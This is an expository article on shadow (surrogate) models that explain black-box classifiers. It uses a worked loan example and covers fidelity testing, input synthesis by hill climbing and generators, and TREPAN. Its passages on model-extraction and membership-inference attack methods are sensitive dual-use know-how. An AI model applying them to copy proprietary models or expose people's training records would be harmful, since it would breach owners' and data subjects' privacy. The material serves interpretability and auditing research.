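# Shadow models of black-box classifiers: how they are built and how their fidelity is tested

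## What a shadow model is and what it is meant to explain

A shadow model is a simple, readable model that imitates a classifier whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The classifier might be a neural network with millions of weights, or a model that a company keeps on its own servers and sells access to over the internet. To learn how it decides, someone sends it inputs, records its answers, and trains a small model, often a decision tree, to give the same answers. If the imitation is good enough, they can read the tree instead of the classifier. Many authors call this kind of model a surrogate model.

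Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish transparency from explainability. People can follow a transparent model directly if they have full access to it. Explainability techniques produce reasons for a model's predictions, usually after training and sometimes with no access beyond the ability to send it inputs. Shadow models are an explainability technique, so Vidal and Ferry's warning that explanations can be "misleading, unstable, or manipulable" fully applies to them. They are meant for cases where an opaque classifier is already making decisions. A lender that can choose its model freely may do better to train a small decision tree from the start.

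### A loan classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and choose the class with the highest probability. That probability is the classifier's confidence in its answer, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Take a lender whose classifier sees four yes/no features of each applicant: a regular income, savings, a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not) and a phone contract. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $p$ be the probability of approval. The classifier computes the log-odds of approval as

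$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -5 + 4\,(\text{income}) + 1.5\,(\text{savings}) + 1.5\,(\text{guarantor})$$

and approves when $p$ is above one half, which happens exactly when the log-odds are positive. The phone contract has no term in the formula and so no effect. An applicant with an income and savings gets −5 + 4 + 1.5 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.622.

| Savings and guarantor | Inputs in each column | Probability of approval without income | Probability of approval with income |
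|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.007 | 0.269 |
| One of the two | 4 | 0.029 | 0.622 |
| Both | 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The classifier takes four yes/no features, which make 16 possible inputs, and approves six of them. Its rule is "income and at least one of savings or guarantor". Nobody outside the lender can see this rule. The example is small so that readers, who are shown the rule here, can check whether a shadow model has found it.

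A decision tree could express this rule with three questions: whether the applicant has an income, savings and a guarantor. Applicants without an income are rejected, those with an income and savings are approved, and those with an income but no savings are approved only if they have a guarantor. In the terms used by State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) in *REASONX*, each internal node of a tree holds a split condition, each leaf holds estimated class probabilities, and the path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions that reads as a rule. One path in the loan tree reads "if the applicant has an income, no savings and a guarantor, approve". State and colleagues count trees as transparent unless they grow large. Readability also depends on the features. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* restricts the method to features that mean something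 in the user's own surroundings, such as savings but not the brightness of a single pixel.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is how often a model's answers match the true labels, which here record whether applicants repaid. Fidelity is how closely the shadow's answers match the black box's. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) defines fidelity relative to a stated distribution of inputs, because a shadow may agree with the black box in one region and disagree in another. Burger also insists on assessing fidelity and accuracy separately, since a shadow may reproduce the black box's errors.

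Suppose the lender finds years later that applicants with an income and nothing else nearly always repay. The classifier gives them a probability of 0.269 and wrongly rejects them. A shadow with perfect fidelity rejects them too, so it is exactly as inaccurate as the classifier. An analyst who changed the shadow to approve these applicants would make it more accurate but ruin it as an explanation, because the change would hide the classifier's error, which is one of the things an auditor most needs to find.

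*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a real case of this kind. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. An explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed this fault, which the accuracy figure did not show, because it copied the classifier's behaviour, including its reliance on irrelevant words.

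### What a query returns

A query is one input sent to the black box together with the answer it returns. How much the builder of a shadow model can learn depends on how much the answer contains. The least informative answer is a label alone, such as "approve" or "reject". *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks (2020)* describes this as the minimum that any model open to queries must provide, and notes that an outsider often sees only the actions of a larger system built around the model. A fuller answer gives the probability of every class. Some owners also give access to gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input feature changes slightly.

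How much an outsider can learn about the loan classifier depends on what it returns. Suppose the outsider submits five applicants, one with none of the four features and four with exactly one feature each. If the classifier returns only labels, all five are "reject", and the outsider learns very little. If it returns probabilities, they are 0.007 for the applicant with no features, 0.269 for income, 0.029 for savings, 0.029 for a guarantor and 0.007 for a phone contract. The unrounded probabilities correspond to log-odds of −5, −1, −3.5, −3.5 and −5. Subtracting the first value from the other four gives 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. An outsider who guesses that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features now has the whole formula, with these four numbers as the weights and −5 as the constant. If the classifier also returned the gradient of the log-odds, one query would be enough.

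A builder who has the target probabilities but trains the surrogate only on class decisions loses the same information. Burger points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 then become the same label.

Computing gradients normally requires access to the model's internals, and the model must be differentiable, like a neural network but unlike a decision tree. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples (2020)* mentions a partial workaround, in which attackers approximate gradients by symmetric differences. They query a point slightly above and a point slightly below the input along one feature and compare the two outputs. This takes two queries per feature, and in practice it needs probabilities, because a label seldom changes over so small a step.

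Researchers define "black box" differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits (2024)* classifies access to a model's gradients as white-box, like access to its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* is stricter and classifies even access to log-probabilities as grey-box, an intermediate level. Researchers who study shadow models use the term more loosely, calling a classifier a black box if outsiders can query it but not inspect it, even when it returns every class probability.

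### Global and local shadows

A global shadow tries to match the black box over the whole input space. A local one tries to match it only around a single input. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. To explain one prediction, LIME generates altered versions of the input, queries the black box on each, gives the versions close to the original more weight, and fits a simple model to the answers, in their experiments a linear model with few terms. Formally it chooses

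$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $G$ is a family of readable models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a candidate $g$ matches $f$ on inputs weighted by their closeness $\pi_x$ to $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is.

Ribeiro and colleagues stress that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, as two loan applicants illustrate. For an applicant with none of the features, gaining an income raises the probability of approval from 0.007 to 0.269, while gaining savings raises it only to 0.029, so income matters far more than savings. For an applicant who has only an income, gaining savings raises the probability from 0.269 to 0.622 and turns a rejection into an approval. Losing the income would change the probability less, so savings matter more near this applicant. Each local account is correct for applicants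 near the one it describes, but neither gives the lender's overall rule.

A global shadow model uses one readable model to cover situations in which the classifier may behave differently. *Context-Adaptive Inference (2026)* warns that such a model may smooth away these differences, and recommends flagging the regions where it is unreliable. This risk applies to the shadow models that follow from the 2020 work described below, because they are global.

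### The other meaning of "shadow model"

In privacy research, "shadow model" has a different and far more common meaning. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether an outsider could tell if a particular record had been part of a classifier's training data. This information can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The attack relies on the fact that models often behave differently on records they were trained on. To learn what this difference looks like, the attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. Because the attacker chose the training sets, they know which records each shadow model was trained on, and can train another classifier to tell from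 a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data.

The paper had 7,083 citations on Google Scholar by January 8, 2026, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026). The privacy method has also grown in scale. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that the leading attacks before theirs trained hundreds of shadow models, each independent of the target.

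None of those models has to be readable. Shokri and colleagues built theirs using neural networks and the same commercial services that had produced the targets. A privacy shadow is useful because its training set is known. An explanatory shadow is a single readable model that stands in for the black box, and it is useful only to the extent that it gives the same answers. From here on, "shadow model" means the explanatory kind.

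In both lines of work, an attacker without suitable training data can synthesize some by searching for inputs that the target labels with high confidence. Shokri and colleagues offer the intuition that such inputs should be statistically similar to the target's own training data. They add that the search may fail for high-resolution images.

### The data view

Patir, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of Black Box Models Through Data-View Extraction and Shadow Model Creation*, put synthesized inputs to work for explanation. Their method has three steps:

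1. Synthesize inputs that the black box labels with confidence.
2. Train a readable shadow on those inputs, with the black box's answers as labels.
3. Turn the shadow into rules that a person can read.

The paper's preprint, *Interpretability of Blackbox Machine Learning Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model (2020)*, makes the case for the first step. It describes training as projecting the real data onto what the model can represent, so two models trained on the same records with different techniques may represent those records differently. Patir and colleagues call this representation the model's data view. They argue that an explanation of a model should start from its data view because the model bases its decisions on it.

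There is a strong case for training a shadow model on the classifier's answers rather than on recorded outcomes. Suppose a lender's records show that people with phone contracts repaid slightly more often, but its classifier ignores phone contracts. A tree trained on the recorded outcomes might well split on the phone contract, and so describe the classifier wrongly. Replacing the recorded outcomes with the classifier's answers is enough to avoid this error, even if the applicants stay the same. The case for synthetic inputs therefore needs a further argument.

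Patir and colleagues cite *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) for the idea of a projection, but the paper gives the idea less support than it appears to. In that paper, a projection goes from the ideal features and labels to the ones actually measured. Recording an income as yes or no instead of as an amount is one example. This happens during data collection, before any training, so the lender's real records have already gone through it.

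Another objection is that synthesized inputs may not come from the same distribution as the training data. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy (2020)* calls this match crucial for the data behind an explanation, because without it the explanation may not fit the model's behavior on the data it was given. Synthesized inputs meet this condition only if the intuition of Shokri and colleagues holds. A confident label is weak evidence that it does, because confidence concerns which class an input belongs to, not how common such inputs are. For example, the loan classifier rejects an applicant with savings, a guarantor and no income at a confidence of 0.881, and it would do so regardless of how many such applicants the lender had seen. A better reason to synthesize inputs is that an outsider often has no training data to use.

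The meaning of "data view" is unclear because Patir and colleagues define it in two ways. In their introduction, they describe it as the objects that the model classifies correctly, but in their method section they use the inputs that the model labels with a confidence of at least 0.7, class by class. Only the confidence definition can guide a search, because checking correctness requires true labels, which a made-up applicant does not have.

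The two definitions give different results in the loan example. All ten rejected inputs pass the confidence threshold, the lowest at 0.731. Of the six approved inputs, only the two with income, savings and a guarantor pass, at 0.881. The other four, at 0.622, do not. A real applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor who repays the loan is therefore in the data view by correctness but not by confidence. The reverse is true of an applicant with all three advantages who defaults.

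The paper is also ambiguous about how much access to the black box is needed. It assumes an outsider who can query the black box for its class probabilities. One of its two methods for synthesizing inputs, a random search called hill climbing, needs only those probabilities. The other trains a neural network, the generator, by passing errors back through the black box, which requires gradients that a service answering ordinary queries does not supply.

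## Synthesizing inputs when the training data are unavailable

An outsider who has no training data can make up inputs and query the black box on them. The loan classifier has only four yes/no features, so 16 queries cover every possible applicant. Shokri and colleagues tested their privacy attack on shopping records with 600 yes/no features, one for each product. That allows far too many possible records to query them all, and a record filled in at random would not resemble a real customer's, so the outsider has to choose which inputs to try. Both of Patir and colleagues' methods search for inputs that the black box labels with high confidence. The simpler method, hill climbing, comes from Shokri and colleagues' attack.

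### Hill climbing

The procedure makes one synthetic record at a time, for a class the outsider picks in advance. It changes $k$ features in each step, and $k$ starts large and shrinks.

1. Fill in a record at random, drawing each feature uniformly from its possible values. Set the best probability so far to zero.
2. Query the black box on the record and read off the probability of the chosen class.
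3. If this probability is at least as high as the best so far, keep the record and update the best. If it is lower, go back to the last record kept.
4. If a record just kept is above the confidence threshold, and the chosen class is its most probable class, draw a random number to decide whether to stop. The chance of stopping and returning the record equals its class probability.
5. After a set number of rejections in a row, halve $k$, but never go below a fixed minimum.
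6. Change $k$ randomly picked features of the last record kept and go back to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of rounds.

Large steps help early in the search, when most records are poor and a big change may find a better region. Once the search finds a good record, changing many features at once would usually make it worse, so small steps work better.

Suppose an outsider wants an approved applicant from the loan classifier, with a threshold of 0.7 and $k$ fixed at 1. One run could go like this:

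| Query | Applicant has | Probability of approval | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savings | 0.029 | Keeps it, since the best so far was zero |
| 2 | Savings, income | 0.622 | Keeps it, but it is below the threshold |
| 3 | Income | 0.269 | Discards it and goes back to query 2 |
| 4 | Savings, income, guarantor | 0.881 | Keeps it and returns it with probability 0.881 |

About 12% of the time, the random draw means that the search does not return the last applicant but continues from it. No change can raise the probability further, but adding or removing the phone contract leaves it the same. Because step 3 keeps ties, the search accepts that change and draws again. Every approved applicant it returns therefore has an income, savings and a guarantor, and on average half of them have a phone contract.

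In the shopping experiment, Shokri and colleagues sorted customers into 100 classes. They started $k$ at 128, halved it after ten rejections in a row, and stopped at 4. Their confidence threshold was 0.2, compared with the 0.01 that each class would get from an even guess. The resulting records had an average confidence of 0.24 and took 156 queries each, so the full set of 30,000 required about 4.7 million queries.

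### What Patir and colleagues changed

Patir and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7. They also shrank $k$ after every rejection instead of after several in a row, and when no features were left to change, they started again from a new random record.

Two steps are missing from their description. One is the comparison in step 3. They write that if a record misses the threshold, the algorithm reassigns $k$ features and tries again, but they don't mention returning to the better record. Taken literally, this is a random walk with shrinking steps rather than a hill climb. However, they say they use Shokri and colleagues' algorithm, so their implementation probably includes the comparison.

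The other missing step is the random draw in step 4, and leaving it out changes which records the search returns. Without the draw, a search for rejected applicants, again with $k$ fixed at 1, returns the first record that passes the threshold. Across all 16 starting points, 29% of the applicants it returns have an income but neither savings nor a guarantor. These are the least confident rejections that pass, at 0.731. Only 12.5% have none of the three, although these are the most confident rejections, at 0.993, and there are two possible inputs of each kind. With the draw, the shares are 25% and 18%. Patir and colleagues describe the resulting dataset as the one with "the least entropy", meaning the most decided answers, but a search that stops at the first record above 0.7 does not minimise entropy.

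### What a confidence threshold removes

Patir and colleagues give three reasons for their threshold. Excluding inputs near the border between classes allows a simpler shadow. A higher threshold might keep only the most clear-cut records and make the shadow too crude, while a lower one might let in records with "no valuable information about the model's view". The loan classifier is small enough that one can check which records each threshold keeps.

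| Threshold | Rejected inputs kept, of 10 | Approved inputs kept, of 6 | Simplest approval rule that fits every kept input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Income, and savings or a guarantor |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2 | Income and savings, or equally income and a guarantor |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | Income |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | Approve nobody |

The four approved inputs lost at 0.7 are those with an income and either savings or a guarantor, but not both. They are the only inputs that show that a guarantor can substitute for savings. Without them the shadow is simpler, as Patir and colleagues promise, but only because it has lost part of the lender's rule. At 0.8 the applicants with only an income are lost too, and a single question about income fits all the remaining inputs.

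A threshold has some merit when the black box's behaviour near the border is mostly noise. A tree that reproduced every irregularity there would be too large to read, and a small tree that covers only the clear cases may be more useful, provided its readers know about that limit. In the loan example, however, the borderline answers follow the same rule as the others.

Researchers who copy models for other purposes often want the inputs that this threshold discards. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that high-entropy inputs, where the probabilities are close to even, describe the decision boundary better. Hill climbing produces some of these inputs before it reaches the threshold. In the trace above, the threshold removes four inputs, including the second query (savings and income, at 0.622). Shokri and colleagues' search made 156 queries for each record it kept, so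 it discarded more than 99% of the answers. Someone building a shadow model could also train on those answers without making more queries, though many would be near-duplicates from the same climb.

### Training a generator

Patir and colleagues' second method trains a neural network, the generator, to produce confident inputs directly. It adapts the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. A generator turns random noise into artificial examples, such as pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. Patir and colleagues put the black box where the discriminator would be, and train a separate generator for each class:

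1. Feed a batch of random noise to the generator, which turns it into a batch of inputs.
2. Pass these inputs to the black box and read its class probabilities.
3. Compare the probabilities with a target of 0.99 for the chosen class and zero for every other class.
4. Pass the error back through the black box, whose weights stay frozen, and on into the generator. Adjust only the generator's weights.

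After training, each new draw of noise gives a new input. No step compares these inputs with real data. A GAN's discriminator is trained on real examples, so fooling it requires some realism. The black box's class probability does not measure realism, although Patir and colleagues write that its output shows "how close it is to the real record". The generator is rewarded only for confidence, and for as much of it as possible. Because the target values add up to 0.99 and not 1, the usual error measures, squared error and cross-entropy, are both lowest at a probability above 0.99.

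Step 4 is the one that ordinary query access does not allow. To adjust a generator weight $\theta$, the builder needs to know how the error $L$ changes with it. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

where $x$ is the generated input and $p$ the black box's probability for it. (With several features, the last two factors become a sum over features.) The builder can compute the first factor from the returned probability and the last from the generator. The middle factor is the gradient of the black box. For a loan applicant with an income and savings, the probability is 0.622, and its rate of change with respect to the guarantor feature is 0.622 × 0.378 × 1.5 = 0.353. This number would move the generator towards applicants with guarantors. A service that answers queries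 returns the 0.622 and nothing else.

Patir and colleagues trained their target networks themselves, so they had access to the gradients. Their results with the generator show what someone with the model file can do. An outsider would probably not get the same results by following the same steps.

### Estimating gradients from queries

An outsider can still train a generator by estimating the missing gradient. *MAZE* (2020), a method for stealing models, and Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, both do this. Instead of testing one feature at a time, they move the input slightly in a random direction and compare the results before and after. Truong and colleagues use the estimate

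$$\hat\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{f(x+\epsilon u_i)-f(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

where $f$ is the quantity to be raised or lowered, $d$ is the number of features, $\epsilon$ is a small step and each $u_i$ is a random direction. One direction can change every feature at once, so $m$ can be much smaller than $d$. The cost is $m$ additional queries, as *MEGEX* (2021) points out. A generator may have millions of weights, so both methods estimate the gradient only as far as the generator's output and compute the rest exactly, inside the generator.

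The gradient estimates can be very rough, as long as they point the generator in broadly the right direction. Truong and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a single random direction per estimate, they needed about 10 million queries to train a copy that was 85% accurate. With ten directions they needed 20 million, because better gradients used up queries that could have trained the copy. When they flipped the estimated direction at random half of the time, the copy's accuracy never rose above 20%.

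Their generator also has a different goal from Patir and colleagues'. They train it together with a copy of the black box, called the student, and reward it for inputs on which the student and the black box disagree. As the student learns, the generator has to find new inputs that cause disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 88.1% accuracy with 20 million queries, compared with 95.5% for the black box. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, it reached 95.2% with 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the black box. These query totals exclude the queries used to choose the method's settings.

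Later work reduces the number of queries by leaving the black box out of the generator's training. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* reports a large reduction for a method called IDEAL, which trains the generator on the student's own probabilities because these can be differentiated without querying the black box. *CaBaGe* (2024) describes IDEAL as querying the inputs on which the student is most confident, so not all researchers who copy models avoid confident inputs. A decision tree has no useful gradients, so someone who wants one as a shadow model would first have to train a neural network as the student and then use the generated inputs to grow the tree.

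Gradients are also hard to estimate for tables of yes/no features, because there is no small step between "no guarantor" and "guarantor". Even if the lender's service accepted fractional values, rounding could ruin the estimate. Moving the guarantor feature from 0 to 0.001 raises the probability of approval from 0.6225 to 0.6228. A service that reports three decimals would return 0.622 and then 0.623, giving an estimated slope of 1 when the true slope is 0.353.

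### Collapse

If one input scores best, a generator rewarded only for confidence can ignore its noise and produce that input every time, which is called mode collapse. In the loan example, training pushes a generator for approvals towards applicants with an income, savings and a guarantor, and a generator for rejections towards applicants with none of the three. A tree could separate these two kinds of applicant using any one of these three features. If it used savings, it would agree with the lender's classifier on only 10 of the 16 possible inputs.

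Patir and colleagues report a similar problem: the generator covered less of the input space than hill climbing, which starts every record from a new random point, and on some datasets the generated inputs varied too little. Their remedy is to train several generators from different starting weights, but they do not measure how much variety this adds. It would add almost none for the loan classifier, because every generator for approvals would end at the same three advantages and differ only in the phone contract, which the classifier ignores. Training several generators helps more when a black box has many separate regions of high confidence.

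Other methods reward variety directly. *CaBaGe* describes DFMS, which rewards inputs on which the student's answers are uncertain, and DisGUIDE, which trains more than one student and rewards inputs to which they give different answers. In *TabKD*, Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) designed a reward specifically for tabular data. They divide each feature into bins, with boundaries where the black box's answers change, and reward the generator for spreading its inputs evenly over all combinations of bins for every pair of features. Their method copied the black box more faithfully than five competitors in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and black box.

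That comparison may make the method look better than it is. Pereira and colleagues gave each competitor 9,600 queries but do not state how many their own method used. Its final phase alone has 400 steps with batches of 128 inputs, which would come to about 50,000 queries if each step uses one new batch. They also report that agreement rises with the share of combinations covered. That share can only grow during training, and agreement usually grows too, so the correlation is weak evidence that covering more combinations raises agreement.

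Covering every pair of features can also miss important combinations. For example, a dataset could contain equal numbers of four kinds of loan applicant: those with all three advantages, those with only an income, those with only savings and those with only a guarantor. Every pair of these features is covered evenly, but the dataset has no applicants with an income and exactly one of savings or a guarantor, the same applicants that the 0.7 threshold removes. Pereira and colleagues suggest trying combinations of more than two features in future work, which the lender's rule would need because it involves three.

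Collapse can also affect the copy instead of the inputs. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, compared attacks that copy graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. One attack synthesizes its own inputs and learns only from the labels that come back. On Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, three runs with different random seeds all produced copies that gave every item the same class, at four of the five query budgets. Zhao and colleagues then repeated the test with ten seeds:

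| Queries | Collapsed runs, of 10 | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 687 | 3 | 47.2% |
| 1,375 | 3 | 50.7% |
| 3,438 | 4 | 48.2% |
| 6,876 | 5 | 44.3% |
| 13,752 | 6 | 44.1% |

More queries did not prevent the collapse. The increase from three collapsed runs to six may be chance, since each budget had only ten runs. The result concerns graph classifiers and is not a failure rate for shadow models of ordinary tables. The black box was unstable on the Computers graph, with an average accuracy of 44.6% and a standard deviation of 22.4 points across seeds, and the same attack reached 90% to 100% fidelity on a graph of computer science co-authors. Still, a builder who trained only one copy on Computers could have got a useful or a useless one, depending on the seed. Repeating the whole procedure with several seeds is an easy way to check for this.

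Patir and colleagues train one generator per class, which gives some protection against this kind of failure because every class gets its own inputs. This does not address a lack of variety within a class.

### Do confident inputs resemble the training data?

Shokri and colleagues' intuition is that records a model labels confidently resemble its training data. Patir and colleagues need a similar assumption, because they take such records to show how the model represents that data.

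A small change to the loan classifier shows how the intuition can fail. Suppose income is measured in multiples of a typical salary and keeps its weight of 4. An applicant with a typical salary, savings and a guarantor still gets a probability of 0.881. An applicant with ten times the typical salary and nothing else gets log-odds of −5 + 40 = 35, which is a probability of almost exactly 1. The lender may never have seen such an applicant, but a search for high-confidence inputs would still select this one over the first, and would increase the income further if the allowed range permitted. Many neural networks behave similarly. If their units are piecewise linear, which is common, the log-odds change at a constant rate far enough out in any direction, and confidence keeps growing unless that rate is zero.

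Synthesized records can also contain impossible combinations of values. Patir and colleagues turned the 14 features of a census dataset into 107, mostly by giving each category its own yes/no feature. A search that flips these features independently can create a person with two countries of birth, unless the builder rules that out.

The shopping experiment tests the intuition indirectly. Shokri and colleagues trained their privacy attack once with real data and once with records synthesized by hill climbing. Of the records that the attack labeled as training data, 93.5% were labeled correctly with real data and 89.6% with synthesized records. But the share of training records that it found fell from 99.4% to 52.6%. The attack did worst on rare classes. Each class for which less than 10% of these labels were correct made up under 0.6% of the training data, and some had fewer than 30 of the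 10,000 records. The black box was trained on too few examples of these classes to assign records to them confidently, so hill climbing had trouble finding examples.

This test measures how well an attack works, which is only indirect evidence of how similar the synthesized records are to real ones. It also used 8 imitation models with the synthesized records instead of 20, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the results suggest that synthesized records are a reasonable substitute for common classes but a poor one for rare classes. This is a serious problem for auditors, because rare kinds of applicant are often the ones they need to check.

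Useful queries do not always have to look real. Truong and colleagues queried the house-number classifier with pure random noise, and the copy they trained on its answers was still more than 84% accurate on real photographs. For the harder CIFAR-10 task, resemblance mattered a great deal:

| Images used as queries | Accuracy of the copy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other objects | 93.5% |
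| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 66.6% at best |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% at best |

A shadow trained on unrealistic inputs may therefore agree well with a simple black box on real ones. That agreement would show that the inputs are useful for training. It would not establish the stronger claim implied by the term "data view", that the inputs resemble the data the black box learned from.

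An outsider may get more realistic inputs by using published statistics. In *First to Possess His Statistics*, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) draw each numerical feature from a normal distribution with a published mean and variance, such as those of income in a country. They note that earlier methods assume the outsider knows each feature's range, which is reasonable for pixels but not for blood pressure or income. On all four of their datasets, this method produced better copies than drawing values uniformly between a known minimum and maximum. However, their statistics were unusually good because, in the main experiments, they computed them from a held-out part of the same dataset. Drawing each feature separately also ignores how features are related, though sampling from a model of real data can reduce this problem.

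### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they need, the variety of inputs they find and the number of queries they use.

| Method | Access needed | Inputs it finds | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying everything | Labels | All possible inputs | One per possible input |
| Hill climbing | Class probabilities | Varied, but only above the threshold | 156 per record in Shokri and colleagues' test |
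| Generator with true gradients | Gradients | Often too similar within a class | Many during training, then one per record to check it |
| Generator with estimated gradients | Precise class probabilities | Depends on whether training rewards variety | Millions in Truong and colleagues' tests |
| Drawing from published statistics | Labels | Plausible values, feature by feature | One per record |

If the features are few and take few values, the builder should query every combination instead of searching. This covers every possible row and requires no threshold. A table with 22 yes/no features has about 4.2 million possible rows, fewer than the number of queries Shokri and colleagues used to synthesize 30,000 records.

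For larger tables, hill climbing is the natural choice when the service returns probabilities and the builder knows little about the population. The builder should keep the low-confidence answers the search collects. Hill climbing becomes less attractive as the number of features grows. Patir and colleagues suggest that in large tables the synthesized records may vary mostly in features that hardly affect the answer.

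A generator makes sense for someone who has the model but not its training data, such as an auditor at a company that has deleted its customer records for privacy reasons. Once trained, it can produce any number of inputs quickly. The auditor should train several generators, reward them for producing varied inputs, and inspect those inputs before fitting a decision tree to them. A generator is hard to justify for an outsider who would have to estimate gradients through a paid service and whose data have many yes/no features.

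When the service returns only labels, hill climbing becomes a random search. Every input scores either 0 or 1, so the search has nothing to guide it toward the right class. It stops at the first input that receives the right label, because there is no confidence to compare with a threshold. Drawing inputs from published statistics still works with labels alone. When good statistics exist, it also needs the fewest queries, since every query gives a usable record.

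## Growing a decision tree with extra queries

The simplest way to build a shadow tree is to take whatever inputs are available, real or synthesized, label them with the black box's answers, and run an ordinary tree-growing program on them. Standard programs such as CART and C4.5 grow the tree greedily. They start with all the inputs in one group, try every possible question, keep the one that best separates the answers, and repeat within each new group. They never revise an earlier question.

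### A tree for the loan classifier

To compare questions, CART uses Gini impurity, the chance that two inputs drawn independently from a group have different answers. It is zero if all the answers agree and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two values. A question's gain is the group's impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the new groups, weighted by size.

Suppose an outsider keeps only the 12 loan inputs that pass the 0.7 confidence threshold, of which ten were rejected and two approved. Their impurity is 1 − (10/12)² − (2/12)² = 0.278.

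| Question | Gain among all 12 inputs | Gain among the 4 with an income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.111 | already asked |
| Savings | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| Phone contract | 0 | 0 |

The program first splits the applicants by income. Among those with an income, savings and a guarantor are exactly tied as the next question, because each of these applicants has either both or neither. Either question separates the classifier's answers perfectly, so the program picks one arbitrarily, for example by column order. If it picks savings, the finished tree reads "approve if the applicant has an income and savings". This leaves out the guarantor, although the classifier gives it exactly the same weight as savings. An applicant with an income and a guarantor but no savings would wrongly conclude from this tree that the lender will reject them.

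The tree omits the guarantor only when the data include no applicant with an income who has a guarantor but no savings. A tie between savings and guarantor is not enough to cause this. The two also tie when the program has all 16 inputs, but it then tests both. If it tests savings first, some applicants without savings are approved and others rejected, so it tests for a guarantor next and recovers the lender's whole rule.

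A feature's absence from the extracted tree is weak evidence that the black box ignores it. In a workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani extracted one tree from each of ten random forests (large collections of trees that vote) trained to predict students' grades. Gender appeared in seven of the extracted trees, and the corresponding forests' average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points on a 20-point scale. For the three trees without gender, the forests' average predictions still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points.

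### Why deep questions run short of data

Each question splits the data, so the program chooses questions deep in the tree using few inputs. For example, holding out a tenth of a dataset of 303 heart patients for testing leaves about 273. In a tree with 15 questions on four levels, the eight questions at the bottom have an average of 34 patients each. With so few patients, a chance pattern can easily determine which question the program chooses.

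Someone learning from recorded outcomes can do little about this, because every extra label requires another real patient. But the builder of a shadow model can get a label for any input by querying the black box. At a node for patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the builder can make up a thousand such patients, query the black box on each, and use the labels to choose the next question.

### TREPAN

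The classic algorithm for this is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. The name stands for "trees parroting networks". It treats a neural network as an oracle, something that answers any query put to it, and works as follows:

1. Query the network on every training input and use its answers as the labels.
2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
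3. Pick the open leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs.
4. Make up inputs that would arrive at this leaf and query the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 inputs including the training inputs.
5. Choose the best question for these inputs and replace the leaf with that question and two new leaves.
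6. Query more inputs at each new leaf. Close the leaf if nearly all of them get the same answer.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when no leaf is open or the tree has 15 questions.

Step 3 grows the tree where it loses the most fidelity. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.95, scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that 5% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first.

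To generate an input in step 4, TREPAN draws each feature separately from its own distribution in the training data (its marginal distribution), subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf. It uses the observed frequencies for yes/no features and a smoothed distribution of the observed values for numerical features. This is quick, but it ignores how features depend on each other.

In step 5, TREPAN can combine several conditions in one question of the form "are at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions true?" It finds the best question about one feature and then tries adding conditions, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. This lets a tree express the lender's rule in two questions, the first about income and the second asking for "at least one of savings and a guarantor".

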